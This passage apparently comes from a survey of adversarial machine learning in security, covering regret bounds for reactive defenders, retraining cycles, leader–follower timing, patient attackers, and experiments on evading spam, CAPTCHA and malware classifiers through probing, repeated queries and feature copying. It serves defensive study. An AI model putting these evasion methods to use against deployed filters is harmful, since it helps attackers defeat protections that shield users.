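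Online learning theory measures such differences by regret, the gap between a player's total loss and the loss of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. If the attacker's profit is the defender's loss, then the defender who chases the last attack has a regret of 0.5 per round, however long the game continues. For the gradual rule, Barth and colleagues prove that after T rounds in a network with m links,

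average regret per round ≤ budget × [ √(ln m / 2T) + (ln m + average of 1/w) / T ]

With the two links above, this is at most 7.6% of the budget after 100 rounds and 0.6% after 10,000. The guarantee requires β to move towards 1 over the rounds, so that each new attack changes the allocation less. It holds for every sequence of attacks, including one chosen by an attacker who knows the rule.

The bound compares the two defences on the attacks that took place, although a fixed defence would have attracted different ones. In this game, that makes the result stronger, because an attacker free to respond to the fixed defence would earn at least as much from it as the recorded attacks would have. The gradual rule therefore also does nearly as well as the fixed defence does against the attacker who best exploits it. This argument works because the defender wants only to reduce the attacker's profit.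 A spam filter also has to let legitimate mail through, so its regret must be defined differently.

A reactive defender can do better than one who plans ahead with poor information. If a company has ten servers that look alike and only one holds anything valuable, a defender who plans ahead but cannot tell which one will spread the budget equally. The attacker's return on spending is then ten times what it would be if the whole budget protected the valuable server. A defender who follows the gradual rule learns which server is valuable from the attacks on it.

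The guarantee on the attacker's return on spending can take a long time to apply. In the example with two links, the formula of Barth and colleagues guarantees that the return is within 10% of its value under the best fixed defence only after about 28,000 rounds, which is over three years at one attack an hour. The rule may learn much faster in practice.

The result also requires the defender to survive each attack, see how it happened, and move the budget without loss. Barth and colleagues acknowledge that reacting is a poor defence against catastrophic attacks, because the defender gets no later round in which to use what it learned. Seeing the attack is harder for a spam filter than for the company they model, because the filter has mistaken any successful evasion for legitimate mail. After data nullification, the defender has no working feature to move effort to.

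### Waiting to see which weakness attackers use

Barth and colleagues take the budget as given, but a defender may also ask how much to spend before any attack happens. In *The Iterated Weakest Link*, Böhme and Moore (2010) model a defender who faces a list of possible attacks and can buy a separate defence against each one. The attacker knows the true cost of each attack, uses the cheapest one that the defender has not blocked, and does not attack if even that would be unprofitable. The defender can only estimate these costs, so it may be wrong about the order in which the attacks will come.

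Böhme and Moore calculated the best strategy for defending an asset worth $1 million against 25 possible attacks. The cheapest attack has an expected cost of $15,000, each one after it costs $1,000 more, and a successful attack costs the defender $25,000. They compared a defender who can buy defences only once with one who can buy more in every round.

| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defences bought with a single chance | Rounds with an attack | Defences bought at the start with later chances | Rounds with an attack |
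|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

A defender with perfect information gains nothing by waiting. At an uncertainty of 1, a defender who can buy later starts with fewer defences and suffers more attacks, but earns a 52.8% return on its security spending, compared with 31.2% for a defender who can buy only once. It learns from the attacks which weaknesses need fixing, so it wastes less money on the others. At an uncertainty of 4 or more, a defender who can buy only once buys nothing, because it knows too little about where the money would help. A defender who can buy later finds it worthwhile to buy some protection from the start because it can react to attacks.

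A rise in successful attacks doesn't prove that a defender has planned badly, because the defender in this model plans for the whole contest and deliberately leaves some known weaknesses open. A short-sighted defender might leave the same weaknesses open because nobody is using them yet, and an observer could not tell the two defenders apart in the first round.

The history of British payment cards shows why the order of attacks is hard to predict. When banks began to require a PIN in shops, fraud in shops fell, as they had expected. But criminals switched to cash machines abroad, which lacked the new protection, and to purchases made without the card present, and they did so faster than the banks had foreseen. Many banks later introduced card readers that check PINs for online payments too.

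Böhme and Moore find that the case for waiting weakens if defences need a large upfront investment. At moderate uncertainty, such costs raise the number of defences the defender should buy before any attack. Their defender also counts only its own losses. An email provider may save money by waiting for a new scam to appear before it buys a defence, but the customers who fall for the scam lose money. A policy that is best for the provider over many rounds can therefore still be bad for the public.

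### When retraining on the latest attack never settles

A defender who reacts fully to the latest attack can fail even when every attack is visible and repairs are free. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) studies adversarial training as a turn-based game. The attacker finds the most damaging change to the current classifier's inputs, and the defender then trains a new classifier on the changed inputs. The training program normally runs both sides before deployment. A defender who retrains on each new wave of real attacks follows the same steps more slowly.

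Balcan and colleagues use a linear classifier to separate a positive class from a negative one. Each feature has an average of μ in the positive class and −μ in the negative class, and the attacker can shift any feature by up to r. They call a feature non-robust if r is at least μ, because the attacker can then push the average of each class to zero or beyond.

Suppose μ is 0.01 and r is 0.02, and the classifier starts with a positive weight on the feature. The attacker shifts the positive class down by 0.02, so its average becomes −0.01, and shifts the negative class up by the same amount. Low values now indicate the positive class, so the retrained classifier gives the feature a negative weight. The attacker's best response is then to shift both classes the other way. This makes the positive class's average 0.03, and the next classifier returns to a positive weight. Although each retrained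 classifier fits the attack it was trained on, its weight has the wrong sign for the next attack.

Balcan and colleagues prove that the weight on a non-robust feature cannot keep the same sign for two consecutive rounds. If enough features are non-robust and the penalty on large weights is strong enough, the classifier never converges. This instability comes from an attacker who can reverse the meaning of a feature, whereas in performative prediction it came from data that reacted too strongly.

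A defender can avoid the cycle by working out the attack before choosing the weights. A weight of size |w| on the feature adds μ|w| to the separation between the classes on average, and the attack removes r|w|. When r is larger than μ, any nonzero weight does more harm than good, so the best weight is zero. The classifier with this weight is also the one at the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. Balcan and colleagues show that an equilibrium always exists in their game and that every equilibrium has the same classifier.

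Best responses don't lead to the equilibrium, which requires the attacker to shift each non-robust feature by exactly μ. With that shift, the feature carries no information, and the defender has no reason to use it again. But once the classifier ignores the feature, the attacker gains nothing from shifting it by exactly μ. An attacker who responds only to the current classifier will therefore do something else, and the feature will look useful again at the next retraining.

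Balcan and colleagues tested this on artificial data with one robust feature, which predicted the label correctly 70% of the time, and about 2,000 non-robust ones. Alternating training produced a classifier with 100% accuracy on unattacked data and 0% under attack. Training that accounted for the attack in advance gave 70% on both, so a defender who compared the two classifiers only on unattacked data would have chosen the first.

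They found a similar difference when they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones. After ten rounds, accuracy under attack was about 20% with alternating training and 80% with the attack worked out in advance. The two methods did about equally well when the defender made only one small adjustment per round. With two or three, alternating training did clearly worse, even though each new classifier fitted the latest attack better. In both this game and the budget game, defenders do worse when they adapt too completely to the last attack.

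The attacker in this game alters both classes, but spammers can alter only spam, which would change the example. If spam is the positive class, lowering the feature by 0.02 in spam gives it an average of −0.01, the same as in legitimate mail. The feature becomes useless, so its weight falls to zero instead of turning negative. Spammers then have no reason to keep altering the feature, and when they stop, the filter can use it again. This resembles the repeated spam game of Dalvi and colleagues, in which the words that spammers added kept going in and out of use. Training in advance would break this cycle too, but working out the attack exactly is easy only because the classifier is linear.

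### Which side moves first

Planning for the attacker's response makes sense if the classifier stays in place long enough for attackers to respond. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that the order of moves in a Stackelberg game depends on how often each side updates.

Spam is one of their examples. If a filter stays in place for months, spammers do best by writing messages that get past that filter. The provider moves first and the spammers follow, as in the usual model. Now suppose the provider retrains every couple of hours and spammers change their messages once a week. The number of people who click during the week then depends on how the filter reacts to the new messages, and hardly at all on the filter that was in place when the spammers wrote them. Sensible spammers will choose messages with that reaction in mind,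 so in effect they move first.

Zrnic and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, the contest approaches the Stackelberg solution in which the slower side leads. A provider can therefore choose whether to lead or follow by choosing how often to update its filter. To find its best strategy as the leader, it has to deploy slightly different filters, wait for spammers to respond to each, and compare the results. If it follows, it only needs to retrain on current data.

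If one side's gain is always the other's loss, following is never worse than leading, because the follower has seen the other side's choice. Filtering isn't like this, because the effort spammers put into disguises brings the provider no benefit. Even so, following can be better for both sides. In a regression example, Zrnic and colleagues let people raise a feature by up to a fixed amount to get a higher predicted score. Suppose the limit is 2 and the true effect of the feature is 1. If the model stays fixed, everyone raises the feature by the full 2. The best fixed model accounts for this by giving the feature a weight of only 0.2, so people gain 2 × 0.2 = 0.4.

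If the model retrains quickly instead, people have to consider how their changes will affect it. When everyone raises the feature by an amount a, the retrained weight is 1/(1 + a²), and the gain is a/(1 + a²). The gain is highest at a = 1, where it and the weight are both 0.5. People gain more by changing less, and the model's loss falls from 0.4 to 0.25. However, the example depends on a regression without a constant term. A constant term would cancel a uniform shift completely, so the order of moves would make no difference.

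Zrnic and colleagues find the same preference in a classification problem closer to spam filtering, where only members of the unwanted class change their features. In simulations, both sides did better when the classifier adapted faster than the attackers, if attackers could make large changes and the unwanted class was not too small. Otherwise, which side was faster made no difference in the long run.

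They point out that, in general, either side may prefer either role. None of their examples shows a fast defender doing worse, but the one-feature filter provides one. The filter's loss was θ²/2 − zθ, where θ is the weight on a suspicious phrase and z is the phrase's usefulness for recognizing spam. Suppose spammers lose zθ from detection and (1 − z)² from the trouble of avoiding the phrase. For any fixed weight, their best response is z = 1 − 0.5θ, the same as before with ε = 0.5. The result now depends on which side moves first.

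| Order of play | Weight θ | Usefulness z | Filter's loss | Spammers' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider commits, spammers respond | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.44 |
| Each side responds to the other's last move | 0.667 | 0.667 | −0.222 | 0.56 |
| Spammers commit, filter retrains quickly | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.125 | 0.50 |

Spammers who expect quick retraining know that using the phrase will raise its weight, so they avoid it more than they would with a fixed filter. The filter then loses half its benefit from the phrase. In this example, both sides do best if the provider commits to a weight of 0.5. Fast retraining does even worse than the performatively stable outcome in the middle row.

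The model treats spammers as a single player, but whether real spammers would show such restraint depends on how many there are and whether they cooperate. A small spammer has almost no effect on the filter's next weights, so it gains nothing by holding back while others keep using the phrase. People do coordinate in some settings. Zrnic and colleagues mention ride-sharing drivers who logged off together to trigger higher prices and then logged back on. If attackers don't coordinate, fast retraining is more likely to lead to the middle row, where the provider's loss is much smaller.

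### Attackers who plan ahead

A single large attacker has more reason to think about what the defender will learn. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) studies a defender who doesn't know what the attacker wants and tries to infer it from the attacker's behaviour. If the attacker knows how the defender learns, it may accept a loss now to mislead the defender.

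Pricing, another of their applications, is the simplest example. Suppose a seller searches between $0 and $10 for the most a regular buyer will pay. The seller starts at $5 and raises the price after each purchase or lowers it after each refusal. A buyer who values the product at $8 and answers honestly will soon pay almost $8. If the buyer refuses the first offer of $5, they give up a $3 gain that day, but the seller concludes that they value the product at less than $5. Every later price is below $5, so the buyer gains more than $3 each time. Similarly, a spammer might hold back its best trick while the provider decides which features to rely on.

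Misleading the learner pays only if the future matters enough. Haghtalab and colleagues assume that the attacker discounts it, so that a gain one round later is worth only a fraction ρ of the same gain now. One reason for this could be uncertainty about staying in business. If a spammer has a 10% chance of being shut down before each new round, ρ is 0.9. The sum of all the discounted rounds is

H = 1 + ρ + ρ² + … = 1/(1 − ρ)

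which is a measure of how far ahead the attacker looks. For ρ = 0.9, H is 10 rounds.

The defender can remove most of the incentive to mislead by waiting k rounds before using any feedback. Whatever the attacker does today then has no effect on the classifier until k rounds later. If the payoff in each round lies between 0 and 1, everything the attacker could gain from that point on is worth at most ρᵏH today. Once this is smaller than some small amount a, the attacker will never give up more than a in the current round. Its behaviour is then nearly the same as an honest best response to the current classifier. Haghtalab and colleagues show that a sufficient delay is

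k = H × ln(H/a), rounded up

For H = 10 and a = 0.01, this is 70 rounds, and for an attacker who looks ten times as far ahead, it is 922. If each round is a day, the defender would have to ignore the last ten weeks of evidence when facing the first attacker and the last two and a half years when facing the second.

Haghtalab and colleagues measure the extra loss from waiting with a form of regret that accounts for the attacker's response. It compares the defender's total loss with the loss the best fixed classifier would have had if attackers had responded to it instead of to the classifiers actually deployed. Otherwise, the fixed classifier would be judged on data that attackers produced in response to other classifiers.

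They apply the method to strategic classification with attackers who alter only inputs from the unwanted class. The underlying algorithm makes a small random change to the classifier, observes the loss, and uses the result to estimate which direction would reduce it. To add the delay, the defender runs k copies of this algorithm and uses them in turn, so that each copy has k rounds to wait between its own deployments. With n features and T rounds, the regret is at most of the order of

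H^(1/4) × √n × T^(3/4) + n²

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Against attackers who never plan ahead, the corresponding bound is √n × T^(3/4).

Total regret grows more slowly than T, so the average per round shrinks towards zero, and the defender eventually does about as well as if it had known the best fixed classifier from the beginning. Halving the average takes about 16 times as many rounds. Quadrupling the number of features doubles the main term. The attacker's patience matters less, since attackers have to look 16 times as far ahead to double that term.

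Patience has a small effect because the rounds are split among the k copies. Each copy handles T/k rounds, so its regret is proportional to (T/k)^(3/4), and the total over all k copies is proportional to k^(1/4) × T^(3/4). Since k is H multiplied by a logarithm, the final bound contains the fourth root of H.

Delay can add even less regret when the defender has a good option to use while waiting. In the pricing problem, the seller tries a new price only occasionally and otherwise charges the best price found so far. For a buyer with a fixed valuation, the total regret is then of order ln T + H ln H. The attacker's patience adds a fixed amount to the regret, however long the game lasts, instead of multiplying it.

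For strategic classification, these results require the defender to know how strongly attackers discount the future and to learn the true label after every round. Haghtalab and colleagues remove the need to know the discount factor in their pricing and security games, but they give no such result for classification. Their theory allows a different attacker each time, as long as every attacker discounts the future at least as much as the defender assumes, a condition that a single very patient attacker would break.

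The advice to wait suits a learner whose attackers would otherwise manipulate what it learns, and which is searching for a classifier that it can eventually keep. It doesn't suit design B in the example of the two filters, where quick repair made B the better design. B's spammers take whatever opening they find, so every day without a repair adds to the damage. If B had to wait 70 days before each repair, it would protect users for only 10 days out of 81. A provider may face both kinds of attacker at once. It could block a new spam campaign immediately and wait before retraining on it, but a patient spammer would learn from the block and plan around it. The regret bound also doesn't cover a defender who reacts immediately to some feedback.

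## Experiments on how classifier design shapes later attacks

In the example of the two mail filters, design B protected users for longer because its reserved features made repairs quick, but the speed of those repairs was an assumption. In 2018, Sethi and colleagues tested part of this assumption by simulating attacks on several kinds of classifier. They argue that a classifier that is hard to evade often gives attackers more information about what legitimate data look like, so the attacks that succeed are harder to detect and recover from. An experimenter can isolate the effect of a design by simulating the same attacker against each one, but the results may not hold for attackers with other aims or knowledge.

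### Five designs for ten features

Sethi and colleagues first extend the two-feature example of data nullification to N yes-or-no features. The legitimate training example has the value 1 for every feature, and the malicious one has the value 0. An attacker who knows nothing submits inputs at random. With N = 10, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs, and only the one identical to the legitimate example nullifies the data.

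| Design | Accepts an input if | Inputs that evade | Chance that a successful input is the legitimate example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | one chosen feature is 1 | 512 of 1,024 | 1/512 |
| All features | all ten are 1 | 1 of 1,024 | 1 |
| Any feature | at least one is 1 | 1,023 of 1,024 | 1/1,023 |
| Majority vote | at least six are 1 | 386 of 1,024 | 1/386 |
| Random half | five features, drawn afresh each time, are all 1 | 32 of 1,024 on average | 1/32 |

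The majority-vote row contains a correction to Sethi and colleagues, who give the evasion probability as 1/2. That is right when N is odd, because half of all inputs then have more ones than zeros. With ten features, however, 252 inputs have five of each. A strict majority rule rejects these, which leaves (1,024 − 252)/2 = 386 inputs that evade, or about 38%.

The last two columns multiply to 1/1,024 in every row, because a random input has that chance of matching the legitimate example whatever the rule is. A strict rule therefore doesn't make nullification more likely on any one attempt. Under a loose rule, attackers tend to find some other successful input first.

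Whether this helps the defender depends on what attackers do after a success. If they kept submitting random inputs, they would need 1,024 attempts on average to hit the legitimate example under every rule in the table. The all-features rule would then be best, because it blocks every other input. A loose rule can be better if attackers pause their probing to exploit their first success and the defender repairs the classifier before they resume. A script might submit 1,024 inputs in minutes, while a repairable breach might keep attackers busy for days, although it also does damage on each of those days. With more features, random guessing stops being a threat to the all-features rule, since 46 yes-or-no features, for example, give about 70 trillion possible inputs.

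The ranking changes when attackers learn from their probes, and majority voting is weakened most. Starting from an accepted input, an attacker can change one feature after another until the classifier rejects the result. The rejected input must have exactly five correct features, so correcting any of the other five gets it accepted again. By changing each feature of this input separately, the attacker learns the correct value of all ten in fewer than 20 probes after the first success. Under the all-features rule, each rejection rules out only one input. Under the one-feature rule, probing is easy but reveals nothing about the other nine features.

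### Measuring whether an attack can be detected

Sethi and colleagues used three measures in their experiments. The effective attack rate, or attack success rate, is the share of attack inputs that the classifier wrongly accepts. The other two measure how closely the attack resembles legitimate data.

Data leakage is the share of attack inputs that a second classifier, trained only on the legitimate examples, would also accept as legitimate. Adversarial margin density uses a panel of 50 linear classifiers, each trained on a random half of the features. An input falls in the panel's margin if the votes for the two classes differ by no more than half of the total, which means that between 13 and 37 of the 50 classifiers consider it legitimate. Then

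adversarial margin density = successful attack inputs in the margin / all successful attack inputs

An attack that matches legitimate data in some features but not in others makes the panel's members disagree. A high density therefore suggests that a defender could notice the attack without waiting for labels and keep it out of future training data. A low density usually means that the attack matches legitimate data in most features. It can also mean that the whole panel classified the input as malicious, since a unanimous vote for either class lies outside the margin. The density does not directly measure how many hours detection or repair would take.

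The simulated attacker sees only whether the classifier accepts or rejects each input. The basic version tries inputs near a seed input and combines the ones the classifier accepts. A more careful version first trains several classifiers of its own on the results, then builds the attack only from accepted inputs on which those classifiers strongly agree.

The attacks ran on five datasets:

- 500 artificial points with ten features, in two compact and widely separated clusters.
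- 1,886 records of mouse movements, with 26 features, from a CAPTCHA that tells people from bots.
- 11,055 web pages, with 46 features, labelled as phishing or harmless.
- Two sets of about 1,500 handwritten digits with 16 features, in which one digit plays the part of the malicious class.

Sethi and colleagues repeated each experiment 30 times and shuffled the records to remove any existing drift. The experiments therefore cover a single attack on a fixed classifier, and the conclusions about later rounds come from the two measures of resemblance.

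### Tight boundaries around legitimate data

A one-class classifier learns only from legitimate examples and rejects anything outside a tight boundary around them. It is the practical counterpart of the all-features rule. Sethi and colleagues compared it with a two-class classifier, which learns from both legitimate and malicious examples and accepts everything on the legitimate side of a dividing line.

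| Data | Classifier | Attack success rate | Data leakage | Margin density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 2 features | one-class | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0 |
| | two-class | 0.89 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Artificial, 10 features | one-class | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0 |
| | two-class | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| CAPTCHA | one-class | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0 |
| | two-class | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

With ten artificial features, a myopic defender would choose the one-class model, which accepted 4% of attack inputs, compared with 99% for the two-class model. But Sethi and colleagues point to the last column, which shows that none of the attacks that got past the one-class model fell in the margin, compared with 28% of those that got past the two-class model.

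But margin density is a share of successful attacks, not a count of them. Of every 1,000 attack inputs, the two-class model let through 990, about 277 in the margin and 713 outside it. The one-class model let through 40, all outside the margin, so it admitted far fewer of the attacks that are hard to detect. The case for the two-class model assumes that the 277 suspicious inputs would lead the defender to the other 713, and that attackers facing the one-class model would turn their 40 successes into a large campaign. Both are plausible, since attackers can resend or imitate whatever works, but the experiment tested neither.

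The one-class model did worse on the CAPTCHA data. The attacker still got 88% of its inputs through, so the tight boundary gave little protection, and the successful attacks still avoided the margin. The artificial data probably make tight boundaries look more effective than they are, because the legitimate points are close together in a mostly empty space. People's mouse movements vary more, so a boundary that includes them has to be looser.

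The leakage figures are hard to interpret. In an illustration with two features, Sethi and colleagues give their one-class defender the same settings as the classifier that measures leakage, so the two should accept roughly the same inputs. On the CAPTCHA data, however, the defender accepted 88% of attack inputs and the leakage classifier accepted 23%. With ten artificial features, the defender accepted 4% and the leakage classifier 67%. The margin densities are easier to compare across designs.

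One-class models were too inaccurate on the phishing and digit data to be worth attacking, so the evidence on tight boundaries comes from synthetic data and one small dataset of mouse movements.

### Voting and random answers

The next design is a voting ensemble, again with 50 linear classifiers that each use a random half of the features. The attacker's success rate against it was within 0.01, on average, of the rate against a single linear classifier that relied on fewer features. Security researchers recommend such ensembles because an attacker has to get many features right to win the vote, but this attacker accepted any input that worked, and about as many inputs worked against either design.

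As with the majority vote over ten features, the ensemble's answers contained enough information for the careful attacker to work out most of what the ensemble had learned. On the phishing data, margin density fell from 0.62 under the basic attack to 0.19 under the careful one. It fell from 0.73 to 0.22 and from 0.66 to 0.16 on the two sets of digits, and from 0.19 to 0.002 on the CAPTCHA data. The attack success rate rose to 0.999 on all five datasets.

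Part of this drop comes from the experiment's setup, because the attacker filters its inputs with nearly the same test that the defender uses. The careful attacker keeps inputs on which a panel of 50 linear classifiers agrees, and margin density counts inputs on which a very similar panel disagrees. A defender who used another signal, such as how often an account sends test messages, might still notice the attacks.

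Randomising a classifier's answers is meant to limit what attackers can learn from them. Sethi and colleagues had the ensemble accept each input with a probability equal to the share of its classifiers that classified it as legitimate. If 80% did, the input was accepted with a probability of 0.8. This lowered the attack success rate by 22.9% on average when the attacker trusted every answer.

An attacker aware of the randomness regained most of the success it had lost by submitting each test input five times and keeping only the inputs that the defender accepted every time. Its success rate rose by 16.7% and ended within 5.1% of the rate against the same kind of ensemble without randomness. An input with half of the votes has a 3% chance of passing five times in a row, while one with 95% of the votes has a 77% chance. Repetition therefore picks out the inputs that most of the classifiers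 accept, which are also the least likely to fall in the margin. The random answers let an attacker learn how close the vote was by repeating a query, which fixed answers would not have allowed.

### Hiding half of the features

If a classifier's answers reveal whatever it has learned, the defender can limit the damage by deploying one that has learned less. Sethi and colleagues removed a random half of the features before training the ensemble. The defender still records the removed features for every input, but they don't affect the answers.

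Suppose the defender in the ten-feature example hides five features and accepts an input if the other five are all 1. An attacker who learns everything about the five visible features still has only a 1/32 chance of guessing the hidden ones correctly. The random-half design in the table gave the same odds, but the attacker could improve them by repeating probes, because only the legitimate example passes every time. Repeated probes can't reveal the hidden features here, because the deployed classifier ignores them.

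The results below are for the careful attacker. The last column gives the share of the attacker's inputs that a separate classifier trained on the hidden features would have accepted.

| Data | Accuracy with all features | Accuracy with half hidden | Margin density with all features | Margin density with half hidden | Accepted by hidden-feature classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 100% | 100% | 0.01 | 0.172 | 0.67 |
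| CAPTCHA | 100% | 100% | 0.002 | 0.075 | 0.65 |
| Phishing | 93.1% | 89.4% | 0.19 | 0.562 | 0.47 |
| Digits 0 and 8 | 97.1% | 95.1% | 0.22 | 0.648 | 0.32 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 99.5% | 94.9% | 0.16 | 0.517 | 0.32 |

Hiding features did nothing to prevent evasion, and about 99% of attack inputs still got through. However, more of the successful attacks fell in the margin, where they could be detected. The share in the margin rose from 19% to 56% on the phishing data but only to 7.5% on the CAPTCHA data, where this test would still have missed more than nine out of ten successful attacks.

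Errors on the phishing data rose from 6.9% to 10.6%, and errors on one set of digits rose from 0.5% to 5.1%. Sethi and colleagues consider this loss of accuracy marginal, but an operator might not, because the extra errors occur every day, whether or not anyone attacks. If a breach raised the error rate by 40 percentage points, hiding half of the features on the phishing data would reduce average error only if it cut the share of days spent in a breached state by more than about nine percentage points.

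The last column of the table limits the claim about recovery, because a defender who responded to the attack by switching to a classifier trained on the hidden features would still accept between a third and two thirds of the attack inputs. The attacker had learned nothing about those features, but still often chose values that this classifier counts as legitimate. Retraining on labelled examples of the attack should do better, but Sethi and colleagues leave methods for that to future work. They show that an attacker would leave useful information untouched, which the quick repairs of design B require. Sethi and Kantardzic later used hidden features to raise alarms in a system called Predict-Detect.

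### Attackers the simulation leaves out

The simulated attacker can use any input the classifier accepts, but spam and malware must also still work. This restriction can reverse the ranking of the designs. Suppose that, in the ten-feature example, an attacker starts with the malicious input and can change at most five features without making it useless. One change is enough to evade the one-feature rule. The majority rule takes six changes to evade and the all-features rule takes ten, so the attacker can evade neither, and nullification cannot happen. Sethi and colleagues accept that robust ensembles make such targeted attacks harder. Their criticism applies to attackers with much more freedom, such as someone who wants to get any automated account past a CAPTCHA.

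The simulation also leaves out attackers who already have legitimate data. In the ten-feature example, such an attacker could read the correct value of every feature from one legitimate message, including any the defender had hidden.

Recent work on malware shows that attackers don't need to know much about the target's features. The attack in *REPLICANT* is developed on a substitute detector trained on different data, and it inserts code from harmless apps into malware. It succeeded 78.8% of the time on average across seven Android detectors and three sets of features, although the attacker could see only the target's accept or reject decisions. *REPLICANT* doesn't test feature hiding. But code from a real app brings all of that app's features with it, including any that the deployed detector ignores, so this attack may change hidden features more than the attacks in the 2018 simulation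 did. The malicious code also remains in the app, so a hidden feature that detects it would still be useful.

A study of a working system comes closer to testing secrecy. Google uses a classifier called Magika to identify the file type of email attachments, so that the right malware scanner can check them. Gmail used the same version of Magika that Google had published. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) therefore tested how much protection Google would get from keeping its own version different and secret. The attackers in these tests knew the general method and had data similar to Google's, on which they could train substitutes for the secret model.

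Retraining the model in secret initially made attacks less successful. Attacks developed on one substitute model succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 90% for same-sized changes by attackers who had the actual model. But training more substitutes brought the success rate back towards its original level. Nasr and colleagues then hid which parts of the file the classifier reads. This resembles hiding features, except that the aim was to prevent evasion. Attackers who trained enough substitutes, each reading slightly different parts, again succeeded more than 90% of the time. They could do this without probing the secret model, although probing reduced the effort required.

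The defense that worked uses a secret key to lightly scramble each file before the classifier reads it. The defender also trains the classifier on files scrambled in the same way. Attackers with 512 substitute classifiers, each trained with a different key, had to change far more of a file and still succeeded only about 20% of the time. Google has deployed this version in Gmail. It protects against attacks developed on substitutes, but Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with enough access to the real classifier could still get past it by probing it extensively.

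These results suggest that hiding features works best when the features describe things that attackers can neither look up nor copy. A provider's records of an account's age and usual recipients are therefore more promising than the words in a message. The experiments on the 2018 datasets did not test this, because they gave the attacker free control over every feature.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

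Relying on a secret design goes against the principle of Auguste Kerckhoffs, a 19th-century cryptographer, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Sethi and colleagues claim that hiding a feature's importance does not directly violate this principle, because attackers may know that the feature exists and the defender only misleads them into thinking that it doesn't matter.

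This is a weak defence, because Kerckhoffs's principle covers how a system works as well as which parts it has. The defender can make a better case by treating the choice of hidden features as the key and assuming that attackers know everything else, including that some features are hidden.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) sets two conditions for a legitimate secret in machine learning. The defender must be able to replace it easily, and attackers must not be able to extract it by querying the system. Hidden features meet the second condition as long as the deployed classifier ignores them. If the defender blocks individual inputs based on hidden features, those features become part of the classifier, and attackers can probe for them like any others.

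The first condition is harder to meet. A defender can generate a new cryptographic key in a moment, but informative features are limited in number, and attackers will remember the ones they have found.

A hidden set of features also differs from a secret key in that the attacker doesn't have to guess it. A defender with 46 features can hide half of them in more than 8 trillion ways, but an attacker who copies legitimate values for all 46 succeeds whichever half is hidden. The simulated attacker in 2018 never tried this, because nothing indicated that features with no effect on the answers mattered. An attacker who had read the study would know that they do, and could start from a genuine input and change as little of it as possible.

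*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) distinguishes between using obscurity as the main protection and as one measure among many. Feature hiding can be one measure among many if the defender has other ways to detect attacks and can develop new features when the hidden ones fail. A defender with no other plan for recovery would depend on the secret in the way Kerckhoffs warned against.

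### Later tests of random and changing classifiers

Researchers disagreed from the start about whether randomness helps defenders. In the same year as the study by Sethi and colleagues, *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang, 2018) reported that adding randomness to both the training and use of random forests, which combine many decision trees, made them harder to evade on spam and intrusion data. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) found that randomness can make a defence more vulnerable to an attacker who repeats each attempt, and advised avoiding it where possible.

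Repeating an attack against a randomised filter can help even an attacker who learns nothing from the attempts. Suppose the filter accepts a particular spam message 20% of the time. If the spammer sends ten copies, there is an 89% chance that at least one gets through. A fixed filter that rejects the message would reject all ten.

Two 2026 papers on preventing attackers from copying a classifier take opposite views of how serious repeated queries are. *ADS-C* (2026) treats any defence that draws new randomness for each query as reversible, because averaging many answers to the same input recovers the original signal. Its own design alters the answer to a given input the same way every time, so repeating a query reveals nothing new. The drawback is that an input that gets a wrong answer will always get that answer.

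*CREDIT* (2026) emphasises that repeating queries reduces how many different inputs an attacker can test. An attacker limited to 1,000 queries who sends each input five times can test only 200 inputs. This seriously hinders an attacker who wants to copy the whole classifier accurately, since that takes many different examples. It matters less for evasion, because a spammer may need only a few inputs that work reliably.

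The 2026 test closest to the 2018 experiments also combines classifiers trained on different sets of features. In *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026) trained ten classifiers and let a randomly chosen third of them answer each query. On 600 artificial examples with ten features, the attack success rate was 100% against a single classifier and 32.49% against the full design. It was 35.63% without the random choice and 51.45% without careful feature selection, so feature selection mattered more. The random choice did slow the attacker down, as the full design took more queries to evade than the single classifier for 78% of inputs, compared with 66% without the random choice.

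These figures are much more favourable to ensembles than those from 2018, partly because the attacker here started with a particular malicious input and looked for a small change that would get it accepted. Sethi and colleagues also expected ensembles to help against this kind of targeted attack. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues didn't measure whether the defender could detect the successful attacks or recover from them. Their design also keeps no features in reserve, since its largest set contains all ten.

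Other defenders use a moving target defence, which changes the classifier over time so that what attackers have learned goes out of date. Rashid and Such (2023) evaluated several of these defences in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* and found that attackers could still evade them at high rates on both Android and Windows. The attackers didn't know at first that the classifier was changing, but they could find this out and sometimes recover important settings of the defence. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) proposes detecting false measurements by combining the decisions of a regularly updated pool of models.

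The argument about hidden features suggests a weakness in such schemes. A new model makes an attacker's knowledge of the old boundary less useful, but legitimate data may look much the same as before. If every model in the pool uses the same features, an attacker who combines outputs from several of them could learn more about the legitimate data than any single model would reveal. Giving each new model previously unused features would avoid this until those features ran out.

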